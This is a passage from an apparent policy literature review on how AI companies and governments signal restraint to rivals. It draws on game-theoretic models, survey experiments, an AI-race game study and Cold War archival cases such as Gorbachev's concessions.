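Quek recommends weighing each component of a signal separately. When a company lets evaluators work inside it, setting up their access is a sunk cost, while the staff time and the risk of leaks are installment costs. If the evaluators are free to publish what they find, the company has also tied its hands. An opportunistic company could probably tolerate everything except publication, so a rival should first check whether the evaluators are free to publish.

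### When the sender expects to become much stronger

Believing any of these signals means assuming that the sender will want the same things later, which is a poor assumption if the sender is about to become far more powerful. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers what might happen if other governments expect the United States to gain a decisive strategic advantage through AI. Patell and Guest doubt that such an advantage is possible, but a frightened government might start a preventive war anyway. The United States might therefore want to show that it would not "trample" other countries, meaning threaten their survival, even if it could. Patell and Guest argue that showing this is in the United States' own interest, because it would also suffer from the war.

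They describe two obstacles. The power shift problem is that a signal reflects the sender's present constraints, while the rival worries about a future without those constraints. A sum that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country that AI had made far richer. The type shift problem is that the sender's character may change. Elections replace the people who made the promise, and those who remain may become more aggressive as they get closer to dominance.

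An appendix to the paper models this as a game. One state is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. It sends a signal, and then its rival decides whether to attack before the AI is ready. If the rival does not attack, the first state gains its advantage and chooses whether to use it. Suppose each side would lose 10 in a war, and an aggressive state would gain 30 by using its advantage, while a restrained state would gain nothing.

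A restrained state would accept up to 10 units of sunk costs to avoid the war. An aggressive state would accept up to 40, because avoiding the war also gives it the chance to dominate. The aggressive state will therefore copy any sacrifice the restrained one would make, and only the aggressive state would accept a sunk cost between 10 and 40. A reader applying Bayes' rule should treat a sacrifice that large as evidence of bad intentions. Installment costs fail to signal restraint for the same reason, since the state bears them whether or not it acts aggressively.

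A penalty can instead apply only to a state that uses its advantage. If the penalty is 35, an aggressive state would lose 5 overall by using its advantage against its rival, so it holds back. Both kinds of state would accept the penalty, so the rival doesn't learn which kind it faces, but it no longer needs to know. This penalty works by making both kinds of state behave alike, unlike the executive's three-month delay, which was useful because it separated sincere companies from insincere ones.

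The penalty for breaking a promise must be at least as large as the gain from domination, and Patell and Guest doubt that lost reputation would come close. American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other states might be unable to punish a country that had become much more powerful than them. Patell and Guest therefore prefer reducible costs, such as a deposit that the state forfeits if it breaks its word. The deposit must also be at least as large as the gain, but it doesn't depend on voters or other states being willing and able to punish the state.

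They also consider foreclosure guarantees, which remove the option of trampling. If AI systems could not or would not help trample another country, neither the size of the temptation nor a change of government would matter. A rival certain of the guarantee would be completely reassured. But certainty is very hard to provide, because the rival has to know that the known systems are harmless and that there are no secret ones.

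### What a rival would have to check

Patell and Guest propose starting with diplomacy. Private assurances are cheap talk, and a rival can check only whether officials keep saying the same thing. Regular meetings still help somewhat with the type shift problem, because talking every few months gives each side a chance to notice a change in the other's aims.

Governments could also ask developers to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how a developer's models should behave. A foreign government can read the document but cannot easily check whether the model follows it. Developers cannot yet reliably make their models refuse what the specification forbids. Anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can also cheaply undo much of its training to refuse, so inspectors would need to confirm that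 the model in use was still the one they had examined.

Another option is to build limits into the chips so that they cannot run models with particularly threatening abilities, though the technology may be several years away. A rival would then have to check that every large data centre used the restricted chips, perhaps by tracking computing power across the United States, which the American government would find intrusive. Even a model that could not design weapons might do general research that led to them, or help build a successor without the limits.

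The deposit could be held in escrow by a third party, which would destroy or keep it if the United States trampled an adversary. Patell and Guest suggest depositing AI chips in a country over which Washington has little control, where Americans could still use them remotely. A rival could check that the chips were there far more easily than it could check what a model can do. It would be less sure that the deposit would still restrain the United States later. The holder would have to notice a breach and act before American forces seized the chips, and losing them would still have to matter to a country that was by then much richer. If the agreement returned the deposit on a fixed date, an aggressive state could wait until then to act.

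They also discuss weapons that fire only in response to an attack, and automatic penalties that would disable American assets after a first strike. Both depend on sensors that either side might deceive. Their less speculative suggestions include giving Congress more say over the first use of force, which would make a breach more politically damaging.

In their view, no single measure would be enough, but several layers together might be. Layers give less assurance when they share a weakness. For example, one hidden data centre would defeat both the model specifications and the limits on chips.

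### How doubt lowers the bar

Patell and Guest reply that their hardest case is unlikely. Real governments are unsure whether AI can produce a decisive advantage, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether it would use that advantage against them. A signal only has to reduce the combined danger to a level that does not justify war.

Suppose the rival would lose 10 in a war and 100 if it were trampled. Attacking is then worthwhile only if the chance of being trampled exceeds 10%. If the rival is certain of the American advantage and thinks there is a 50% chance that Washington is aggressive, only a signal that lowers this to 10% would dissuade it from attacking. By Bayes' rule, restrained states would have to be nine times as likely as aggressive ones to send that signal.

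If the government instead thinks that each of the three conditions is 50% likely, the chance of being trampled is 12.5%. To prevent war, a signal then has to lower the government's estimate of American aggression only from 50% to 40%, which takes a ratio of 1.5. A signal as strong as the executive's three-month delay, with a ratio of 3, would prevent war in this case but not if the government were certain of all three conditions. The rival may also expect to catch up, in which case restraint needs to last only until then.

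The type shift problem could undo this. On the same figures, a government fully convinced of America's present restraint would still attack if it knew the advantage was coming and saw more than a 10% chance that a later administration would turn aggressive.

The reply is persuasive about war but much less so about whether a signal can slow a race, because a rival risks far less by speeding up its own AI programme than by attacking a nuclear power. A signal might reassure a government enough that it does not bomb American data centres, yet leave its trust far below the 2/3 at which it would slow down.

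### Why reassurance is harder than showing resolve

Fearon and Quek wrote mainly about senders who want to show resolve, meaning a willingness to fight. The sender of a safety signal wants to show that it will not take advantage of others. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that this is systematically harder to show than resolve, though not impossible.

Changes in power are one reason. Others can take a rising state's threat to fight seriously because the state will only become more willing to fight as it grows stronger, but if it cooperates, it may be doing so because it is weak. Yoder's example is China, which cooperated with the United States in the early 2000s. American observers could not tell whether this reflected China's goals, because a hostile China would also have wanted to avoid opposition while it grew.

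A lagging AI company that calls for caution presents the same difficulty, since an opportunist in its position would also want the leader to slow down. A leader's decision to pause may be no easier to interpret. A leader so far ahead that it would lose little by pausing, as in the model of Roussel and colleagues, is likely to pause, but an opportunist with that lead might pause too.

Reassurance also tends to hurt honest senders. A state that buys weapons to show resolve ends up better armed, which partly offsets the cost. A state that disarms to show goodwill becomes more vulnerable, both to the state it is reassuring and to everyone else. An AI company that pauses to reassure one competitor likewise falls behind all the others. Rosenstock notes that signals that require large sacrifices may be incompatible with competitive success. If only 25% of security-seekers could withstand the delay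 in the earlier example, while 20% of opportunists would still copy it, the executive's estimate would rise only from 0.5 to 0.56.

Promises of restraint are also harder to enforce at home than threats, because voters tend to punish a leader who backs down more than one who turns out tougher than promised. Yoder cites experiments in which breaking an assurance hurt leaders politically less than abandoning a threat, or not at all. Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment by Takei (2025) in which the political damage from breaking assurances could make them credible, so the evidence is mixed.

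Finally, it is often unclear what an act of reassurance is about. A state making threats wants others to know which issue it cares about most, because it hopes for concessions on that issue. A state trying to look harmless has a reason to obscure its priorities and to attribute its unfriendly acts to an aim the other side does not mind. In the 1930s, Nazi Germany presented its expansion as the reunification of ethnic Germans.

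Honest states suffer from this ambiguity too. Britain had trouble judging the United States in the late nineteenth century, when the two quarrelled over issues in the Western Hemisphere that mattered far more to the Americans. They later turned out to agree on most of the larger questions.

AI adds to this ambiguity. Hickey (2024) argues in *The GPT Dilemma* that the overlap between civilian and military uses makes it hard to tell what a state intends when it develops and deploys a model. For example, a government seeking military dominance can say that its models are for hospitals.

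Yoder sees a partial remedy in limited opposition that does not depend on the other side's behaviour. A hostile state that expects some containment however well it behaves gains less by pretending to be friendly, so fewer hostile states will pretend and cooperation becomes better evidence of good intentions. In AI, a government might keep moderate export controls in place whether relations are good or bad. The risk, on the spiral reading, is that a frightened rival takes the permanent controls as proof that trying to reassure that government is pointless.

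Schelling observed that "stop or I'll shoot" implies a promise not to shoot someone who stops. A threat to sabotage bids for AI dominance likewise implies a promise not to sabotage those who make no such bid, so even a policy based on deterrence depends on reassurance, which is harder to signal than a threat.

### One act, several readers

A sender usually has one audience in mind, but a public act reaches every audience. Rosenstock asks how the same public signal might mean different things to workers, competitors, customers and regulators, and warns against assuming that a misleading signal must be dishonest. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that companies may count costs differently from governments, or from companies in other countries.

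Withholding a dangerous model is the clearest case of a safety signal that also announces a capability, because a company cannot explain the decision without revealing that the model is dangerous. In April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page account of its Claude Mythos Preview model and, as the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes, gave access only to selected partners because of the model's cyberattack abilities. A competitor could reasonably take the lost sales as evidence that Anthropic was sincere. A foreign military planner would be more interested, also reasonably, in the fact that an American company had such a model and that American firms were using it.

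A safety-minded reader may see a limit on what a model will do as caution, while a researcher excluded by it may see an attempt to stay ahead. In June 2026, when Anthropic restricted the help that Claude Fable 5 would give AI researchers, one critic quoted by Fortune (2026) complained that "concentrating these capabilities" would slow scientific progress.

Governments face the same difficulty. Patell and Guest suggest that the Pentagon could reassure rivals by tightening oversight of secret programmes for AI-derived weapons, but concede that announcing this might suggest such weapons were coming. Anthropic's refusal to let the American military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons might have reassured foreign governments, but it led to a dispute in which the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. Foreign governments may also doubt that companies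 act independently. Patell and Guest quote research by Xiao, who found that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power.

Senders can try to choose who receives a signal by choosing the channel. A private assurance does not alarm third parties, but it is cheap talk, because no audience knows enough to punish a breach. A public commitment ties the sender's hands, but it also reaches the people it is likely to alarm. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner therefore recommend that governments practise signalling in simulated crises and in talks with allies and competitors, to learn how the other side interprets a signal before they have to depend on it.

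## Experiments and surveys: how people read a rival's restraint

A rational executive would use Bayes' rule to interpret a rival's delay, but real executives may not. Researchers can measure how people respond by putting them in a game or an imaginary crisis, randomly varying one detail and comparing the results. One such experiment simulates a race between AI companies. Others, about islands, armies and nuclear programmes, come closer to testing when people believe an adversary will hold back.

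### An AI race between two strangers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han had pairs of strangers play two companies developing the same technology. In each round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it one and a half steps. Unsafe also earned 1.4 points more in that round, whatever the other player did. From the fifth round on, the race had a one-in-five chance of stopping after each round. The company that had gone furthest when the race stopped won 100 points, and tied players split the prize.

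Only players who won or tied risked a setback, which would wipe out everything they had earned in the game. The risk grew with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, reaching a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for someone who always chose it. The rules imply these average scores for a player who makes the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Both Unsafe | Safe against an Unsafe rival | Trust in the rival needed for Safe to pay |
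|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 5 | No amount is enough |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 27 | 5 | 68% |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 7 | 5 | 3% |

At 10%, Unsafe earns a player more whatever the rival does. The 60% and 90% versions are both trust dilemmas, but they require very different amounts of trust, so players should have been much more careful at 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered a prediction of more Safe choices at 90%, but the two groups behaved almost identically. The researchers also expected people's appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, to affect how often they chose Unsafe, but it did not.

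Players facing the 10% maximum, a group the researchers added later, did choose Unsafe more often than the others, by about a third of a standard deviation. One caption in the paper states the reverse, apparently by mistake, since the regressions and the model both contradict it. People may have noticed whether the danger was small or large without working out how much trust it called for.

The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. After exclusions and dropouts, their main analysis covers 2,888 choices by 338 players, 44% of them South African.

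The clearest pattern, which the researchers had not planned to test, was that players tended to copy their rival's last move, whether Safe or Unsafe. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high. A player who would otherwise have had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe would then have had about a 70% chance.

The strength of this effect depends on the statistical model. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered a different one, which allows each pair its own general level of recklessness. In that model, a rival's Unsafe move raises by only about a third the odds that a player who had just chosen Safe will choose Unsafe, and the result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057). This model may hide part of the effect, since two players who provoke each other will both look reckless. Fernández Domingos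 and Han warn that the figures are associations, because each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the race.

The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe choices is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step of lead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this was statistically significant only when the analysis controlled for the player's first move. When players had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect reversed, and those who were ahead were more likely to choose it again. An AI company that has taken a lead by rushing might keep rushing.

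### Copying as an explanation

To explain the results, Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model whose players each have one of four habits. Some always choose Safe, some always choose Unsafe, and the rest copy the rival's last move after opening with either Safe or Unsafe. Players compare average scores and tend to adopt the habit of someone who scores higher, so successful habits spread. They also occasionally change habit at random.

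In the model, when players imitate success fairly strictly, always choosing Unsafe becomes the most common strategy at a 10% risk. The best strategy at 60% is to open with Unsafe and then copy the other player, while at 90% it is to open with Safe and then copy. The model matches the direction of the experimental results, with a small difference between the two riskier versions and a larger one between them and the 10% version. The researchers had added the 10% group because the model predicted a clearer difference there, and the experiment confirmed that prediction.

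However, the model fits the data best when scores barely affect which habits its players copy. At the best-fitting setting, a player who meets someone scoring 10 points more adopts that person's habit 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A process this close to random can match the behaviour of three groups even if real people follow none of the four habits.

The copying habits do show how a first move can affect the rest of the race. Two copiers who make the same opening move, Safe or Unsafe, repeat it throughout. If one opens with Safe and the other with Unsafe, they alternate, and each retaliates when the other has already returned to Safe. Real developers could fall into the same pattern if each responds to its rival's last release while the rival is already slowing down.

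The experiment cannot show how players read each other, because someone who matches an Unsafe move may be afraid of losing or may have decided that the rival is greedy, and the choice looks the same either way. The players also saw far more about their rivals than AI companies do, including the rival's last choice, score, progress and accumulated risk. Nobody could make a promise, explain a delay or hide a model. The results are evidence that people respond to restraint they can see, but not that they would believe a rival that only announces restraint.

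### Keeping and breaking promises

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, tested whether people believe a rival's promise not to ask for more. In March 2018 they asked a nationally representative sample of 1,028 American adults to respond as policy advisers to an imaginary crisis set in 2025. China demands that the United States recognise Chinese sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. China's leader says he looks forward to peaceful relations, but threatens "active measures" if Washington refuses.

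The researchers randomly varied whether China or the United States had military superiority in the region, and what China's record was. Every participant read that China had agreed with Vietnam in 2020 to divide another group of islands. Some then read that China had kept to the deal for five years, and others that it had recently pressed Vietnam for more.

Participants rated how likely China was to keep challenging American forces even if it got the islands. The researchers used the answers to score the credibility of China's assurance from 0 to 4, where 2 meant even odds. The score averaged 1.72 when China had made further demands on Vietnam after a deal and 2.06 when it had kept the deal. Military superiority lowered the score from 1.99 to 1.81. China's good record also made participants about 13% less willing to resist its demand, and it did not make China's threat less believable.

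So keeping a promise can make a rival more trusted without making it look weak. But even after five years of good conduct, the average participant thought China was about as likely as not to seek further gains. China's record in the story accounted for only about 2% of the variation in the answers.

The finding about power is a problem for the leader of an AI race. Rivals may believe that the leader will pause this year, because it has little to lose by pausing, but still doubt what it will do with its lead afterwards.

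Takei's *International Reputation Costs and Assurances* reports a survey experiment in the United States in which participants considered imaginary military build-ups by China and Japan. When a state violated a commitment to peace, participants found its future commitments less credible, and the loss of credibility was greater for a rival country. Takei concludes that a state's reputation abroad can, with some limitations, make its assurances reliable, because the state would lose that reputation by breaking them.

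This works only if the state still cares whether others will believe it later, and Patell and Guest doubt that a state about to become dominant would. A participant could also distrust a state after it breaks a promise without ever having thought of what it would lose from a breach as a reason to trust it beforehand.

### Do people notice the price of a signal?

In Quek's experiments on threats, participants rated a threat with a high installment cost 4.35 out of 6 and one with no cost 4.00, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.147). Quek suggests that people may give less weight to future costs and may suspect that the sender will stop paying. This result is discouraging for a company that pauses, because most of the cost of a pause comes in installments.

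People also believed many threats that cost nothing. In the sunk-cost experiment, 54% of those who read about a free threat found it credible. Quek assigned participants to the four experiments at random, and only the description of the costs differed, yet ratings of free threats ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. That range is wider than the 0.85 improvement from a high sunk cost. So the way a sender describes a signal may matter as much as what the signal costs.

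Quek's earlier experiments, from 2016, used real players as both senders and receivers. Senders assigned a strong resolve were more likely to pay for a signal, as signalling theory predicts, but receivers were just as likely to give way whether or not the sender had paid. If companies behave similarly, one that gives up revenue to show good faith may think it has sent a strong signal while its competitors barely notice.

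These experiments tested threats, not promises of restraint, and they were also very simple. *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design* (2023), by Brutger, Kertzer and others, replicated and extended a range of survey experiments, varying how much information the story gave. It made no substantive difference whether the situation was hypothetical, but extra detail weakened the effects. Quek deliberately removed such detail to isolate the effect of cost. People hear about a real pause alongside news of lawsuits, share prices and the company's last product, so its effect is likely to be smaller than in a story about Country X and Country Z.

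### Hawks, doves and the Iran deal

*The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) reports two survey experiments on why people disagree about the same signal. Both were run on members of the American public and concerned the 2015 agreement in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. Respondents differed in how costly they thought a signal was, whereas signalling models usually assume that everyone sees the same cost. Costly signals pushed people further apart, because those who needed reassurance least were the most likely to change their minds.

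Kertzer and colleagues attribute this to motivated scepticism, in which people accept evidence that fits their general outlook and find fault with evidence that does not. Doves, who already think cooperation with adversaries is possible, see a concession as good news, while hawks, who expect adversaries to exploit cooperation, look for reasons to doubt it.

People who follow Bayes' rule can also move further apart, so a growing gap does not prove that anyone is biased. The expensive three-month delay that should raise one reader's trust from 0.50 to 0.75 should raise a hawk's only from 0.10 to 0.25, which widens the gap between them from 40 points to 50. But the same delay should raise the trust of someone who starts at 0.90 only to 0.96. If the most trusting people move furthest, correct reasoning is a poor explanation, unless even they had serious doubts at the start.

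A company choosing its next signal would want to know which explanation applies. Enough independent evidence will eventually persuade a suspicious competitor that reasons correctly, but repeating a signal to one that finds fault with everything the company does is a waste of money. Kertzer and colleagues conclude that a sender has to know something about its audience's outlook, which for an AI company means learning who makes decisions at the rival firm and what they already think of the company.

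Politicians vary in a similar way. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, ran an experiment on members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Both sunk costs and tied hands affected how resolved members thought a state was. Members differed widely in how credible they found the signals, and the differences followed their general views on foreign policy, not their military or political experience. Hawks and doves with years in office may therefore still disagree about how credible a rival's pause is.

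In *Shooting from the Hip*, Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer argue that people who rely on intuition tend to favour the deterrence model, while those who think carefully tend towards diplomacy. Their evidence includes an experiment under time pressure, a survey of thinking styles and an analysis of what American officials wrote and said during the Cold War. If they are right, an executive who has to answer a rival's announcement within an hour is more likely to interpret it using the deterrence model than one who has a month to think about it.

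### Seeing it from the other side

Advisers who worry about misperception often recommend imagining the situation from the rival's point of view. Kertzer, Brutger and Quek tested this advice in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024), a survey experiment on the Chinese and American publics. They examined whether people fail to realise how their own country's defensive measures look to the other side. The answers were consistent with a security dilemma, especially among Chinese participants.

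Asking people to take the other side's perspective changed the policies they preferred, but it could often lead them to favour escalation. In a monograph for American policymakers and security practitioners on how people in the two countries reason, Abbe (2026) also warns that perspective-taking and empathy carry risks.

One explanation is that a person who imagines being the rival has to guess the rival's motives. An American official might picture a Chinese government frightened by chip export restrictions and decide to ease them, while another might picture a government determined to catch up and decide to tighten them. Cebul and colleagues cite earlier work by Kertzer and Renshon in which perspective-taking strengthened people's existing inclinations about using force.

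Even an accurate view of a rival can justify escalation. A developer that correctly realises how much it frightens its rival should expect the rival to race, and may then decide to race too. Understanding the rival's fear helps only if the developer uses that understanding to find a way to reduce it, such as an inspection the rival could carry out itself.

### From survey participants to officials and executives

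Most participants in these experiments were members of the public, who will never decide whether to match a rival's pause, though that may matter less than it seems. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental treatments that researchers had tried on both political elites and ordinary citizens, and found that political scientists exaggerate how differently the two groups respond. Gaps in their political attitudes also owe much to basic differences in the groups' make-up rather than to elites' expertise.

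Cebul and colleagues expected policymakers to pay more attention to assurances than the public does, because experienced decision-makers think further ahead. When they repeated their analysis on the participants who most resembled policymakers, the results were similar. They argue that the size of the effects might differ among real policymakers but the direction should not.

Officials and executives rarely decide alone. *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), by Wayne, Mukaigawara, Kertzer and Holmes, reports a large experiment in which groups and individuals judged an adversary's resolve. Groups began with higher estimates than individuals and changed them less when given new information. A safety signal may therefore change the views of a cabinet or a board less than surveys of individuals suggest.

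Kertzer, Holmes, LeVeck and Wayne found in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making* (2022) that groups were as prone as individuals to several biases that favour conflict, and that groups with more varied members did no better. One of these biases is reactive devaluation, in which people think less of a proposal because an adversary made it. AI developers could easily discount a competitor's call for everyone to slow down for this reason.

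Another problem with surveying officials is that they may not say what they think. For *Under Pressure*, Cerny and Truex (2024) conducted more than 50 interviews and surveyed nearly 500 American foreign policy and national security professionals about China. They found a noticeable variety of opinion, but many participants described "hawkflation" or groupthink, and roughly a quarter of those surveyed reported professional pressure. A Chinese analyst who read Washington's public debate accurately could therefore still overestimate its hostility.

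American foreign policy elites have also consistently overestimated how isolationist their own public is. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (2026), by Kertzer and others, found this by combining seven pairs of surveys from 2004 to 2024, covering 4,852 elites and 13,687 other Americans. An official who refuses to negotiate with a rival because they believe voters oppose foreign agreements may be wrong about the voters.

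Less of this evidence applies to company executives. The elites in these studies work in politics and foreign policy, while a chief executive has to think about customers, investors and staff who might leave for the rival, and may know the rival's chief executive personally. Her starting beliefs could be quite different from a legislator's even if both respond to a new signal in the same way.

None of these experiments asked participants to judge an AI company's pledge or pause, or to predict whether China or the United States would keep an AI safety agreement. The closest substitute is the experiment about China's imaginary deal with Vietnam, but its participants knew whether China had kept its word. A competitor watching a training pause from outside usually does not know whether training has stopped.

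Scores such as 2.06 out of 4 are also weak evidence of what people would do. A small rise in the average could mean that many people became trusting enough to hold back or that nobody did. Measuring this would take a game with real choices. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest adding commitments, monitoring and coordinated slowdowns to their game. One player could announce a pause that might or might not be genuine, and the researchers could record what the other player believed and whether that player then chose Safe.

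## Historical records: how governments judged rivals' intentions

Participants in survey experiments judge invented countries and have nothing at stake, but historians can sometimes study how governments judged real rivals. Public statements are a poor guide to what officials believed, because a president may call a rival dangerous to get a defence budget through Congress, or trustworthy to get a treaty ratified. Archives hold the memos, minutes and intelligence estimates in which officials told each other what they believed and why.

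Before his first summit with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, at Geneva in 1985, President Reagan evidently dictated a memo that the National Security Archive has since released. He wrote that the United States would never let the Soviets win an arms race. He also wanted no talk of winners and losers after the summit, because claiming victory "would set us back". A Soviet analyst relying only on Reagan's speeches would have known that he was determined not to lose an arms race, but probably not that he wanted to avoid claiming victory after the summit.

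### What leaders notice and what intelligence services notice

For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), Yarhi-Milo, one of the political scientists who ran the Knesset experiment, reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials. She tested three explanations of what evidence governments use to judge an adversary's long-term intentions.

The behaviour thesis, which follows signalling theory, is that observers judge a rival's intentions by its costly signals, such as signing an arms treaty or leaving a foreign war. The capabilities thesis is that they judge by the rival's arsenal, trusting the rival more when the arsenal shrinks and less when it grows. An arms treaty can separate the two theses, because observers should change their minds when the rival signs if the behaviour thesis is right, but only when the rival cuts its arsenal if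 the capabilities thesis is right.

Yarhi-Milo's own explanation, the selective attention thesis, is that the evidence people notice depends on their beliefs and jobs. Leaders notice evidence that fits their expectations. They also notice vivid evidence, such as their impressions of the other leader in a private meeting, even if it required no sacrifice from the rival. Intelligence services notice what they are equipped to measure, mostly weapons.

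She examined American judgements of the Soviet Union under President Carter and in Reagan's second term, and British judgements of Nazi Germany. In each case she checked whether opinions changed when each thesis predicted they would, and whether officials gave the predicted evidence as their reason. The selective attention thesis fit the evidence best in all three cases. The intelligence services repeatedly treated the rival's arsenal as the main evidence of its intentions, but no group of civilian leaders did.

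Members of the Carter administration read the same Soviet actions very differently. In February 1978 Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, sent Carter a table that sorted Soviet behaviour into benign, neutral and malignant. The table did not mention Soviet weapons, although Moscow was building them quickly and Brzezinski was the administration's leading hawk. He saw the Soviet intervention in Ethiopia as part of a larger plan, while Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, saw it as opportunism. Vance called the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 an "aberration". The invasion persuaded Carter that Brzezinski was right, partly because Carter thought he had established an honest rapport with the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, six months earlier.

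American intelligence agencies in the same years inferred Soviet intentions from Soviet strength. Agencies that rated Soviet forces more highly also expected a more aggressive foreign policy. George Tenet, a later director of central intelligence, admitted that intelligence is "much better at counting heads than divining what is going on inside them." Some of the counting was also circular, because analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate future Soviet forces, then used the estimates as evidence of those intentions.

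Yarhi-Milo did not try to determine whose judgments were right, because that would have required knowing what Soviet and German leaders intended. All the observers she studied were British or American, because comparable records from undemocratic governments are unavailable. Her study therefore cannot show whether Soviet leaders judged Washington in the same way, or whether Chinese leaders do now.

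### Gorbachev's concessions, 1985 to 1989

Gorbachev's attempt to convince the United States that the Soviet Union had changed is the best-documented case of successful reassurance, but it took years and persuaded different people at different times.

| Gorbachev's step | Reagan and Shultz, his secretary of state | Weinberger, his defence secretary until 1987, and the intelligence estimates |
|---|---|---|
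| 1985–86: arms control proposals | Unconvinced | Unconvinced; the estimates treat the proposals as propaganda |
| 1987: accepts unequal cuts in intermediate-range missiles | Begin to reconsider | Unconvinced |
| Early 1988: announces and begins withdrawal from Afghanistan | Largely persuaded | Unconvinced |
| Mid-1988: proposes competitive elections and free speech | Persuaded | Unconvinced |
| December 1988: announces unilateral troop cuts | Already persuaded | The estimates change only in mid-1989; Weinberger never does |

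The early Soviet proposals required Moscow to give nothing up, so Reagan had good reason to discount them. The missile agreement was different because the Soviet Union gave up more than the United States did. The Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan mattered even more to Reagan and Shultz because it broke with the Brezhnev Doctrine, under which the Soviet Union claimed a right to intervene wherever communist rule was in danger. At the Moscow summit in May 1988, Reagan said that his description of the Soviet Union as an "evil empire" belonged to "another time, another era". Yarhi-Milo also credits the reforms that Gorbachev put to a Communist Party conference that year. The conference met in the summer, after Reagan's remark, so its proceedings could have confirmed his change of mind but not started it.

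Others in Washington drew the opposite conclusion from the same events. Shortly before the missile treaty was signed, Reagan received *Gorbachev's Gameplan*, a secret memo by Robert Gates (1987), then deputy director of central intelligence. Gates argued that Gorbachev wanted a "breathing space", a period of calm abroad in which Soviet leaders could repair their economy without spending more on arms, and that the Soviet Union would then be a stronger adversary. He pointed out that weapons production had not slowed and that Moscow was still sending more than a billion dollars a year to Nicaragua.

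Gates also predicted that Gorbachev would offer bolder concessions, including cuts in conventional forces that were "possibly unilateral", and that these would test the Western alliance. A year later Gorbachev announced such cuts in a speech to the United Nations. Because Gates had already explained such concessions as a manoeuvre, the cuts could not count against his view.

The speech still surprised the intelligence community as a whole. According to the National Security Archive (2018), analysts had judged in an estimate two weeks earlier that Moscow would prefer to negotiate mutual cuts, and might pass off a reorganisation of its forces as a reduction. Gorbachev instead announced that he would cut 500,000 of his 5 million troops and withdraw 10,000 tanks from Eastern Europe, without asking for anything in return.

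Gorbachev would soon have to persuade a new American administration. George H. W. Bush, who had just won the presidency, told him on the day of the speech that he needed time to review the issues. Brent Scowcroft, Bush's national security adviser, later dismissed the speech as a "largely rhetorical flourish" and argued that an early summit would only help Soviet propaganda. The archive's editors think this caution delayed possible disarmament by at least a year, since Bush did not sign the treaty halving strategic weapons until 1991.

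In its retrospective introduction to the intelligence memo *Status of Soviet Unilateral Withdrawals*, the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media notes that Soviet conventional forces in Europe would have outnumbered NATO's even after Gorbachev's cuts. Some of Bush's officials suspected the cuts were a scheme to divide the United States from allies such as West Germany. Senior Italian officials complained to an American envoy that if the public felt less threatened, governments would struggle to maintain defence spending. Gorbachev's sincerity hardly mattered to officials with that worry, because reassuring the public would shrink their budgets either way.

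The intelligence estimates were the slowest to change. Yarhi-Milo found one, published five days after the Berlin Wall fell in November 1989, that still warned of a possible unprovoked attack on Western Europe.

### Why Reagan believed him

The timing of Reagan's and Shultz's change of mind fits signalling theory fairly well. Proposals that required little sacrifice from Moscow left them unmoved, and they reconsidered when Gorbachev began to give things up. But Reagan was also impressed by gestures that Moscow could make easily, such as granting exit permits to people whose names he had privately given to Gorbachev. And the troop cuts, the biggest military concession, came after he and Shultz had made up their minds.

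Weinberger's views are harder to explain with signalling theory. He wrote in 1990 that Gorbachev had accepted exactly the treaty Reagan wanted, but that neither this nor the retreat from Afghanistan meant the Soviet Union had abandoned its "long-term aggressive designs". Yarhi-Milo takes such cases as evidence that people can ignore even costly signals. However, Weinberger may have reasoned correctly from a mistaken belief that a hostile Soviet Union would have been just as likely to sign. The record does not show which explanation is right, and his private papers were still classified when Yarhi-Milo wrote.

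Economic weakness, which few people disputed in 1987, could also explain the Soviet concessions. The EastWest Institute's *How Should America Respond to Gorbachev's Challenge?* (1987) described a stagnating economy, a widening technological gap, and the most far-reaching overhaul of the Soviet system in over half a century. The Heritage Foundation's *Back to the Future?*, from the same months, compared Gorbachev with Nikita Khrushchev, whose partial liberalisation had not changed Soviet priorities abroad. It called helping Gorbachev a "grave mistake" and recommended penalising bad behaviour heavily enough to deter him. The argument for this deterrence reading is sound, since an opportunist short of money might make the same concessions as a security-seeker.

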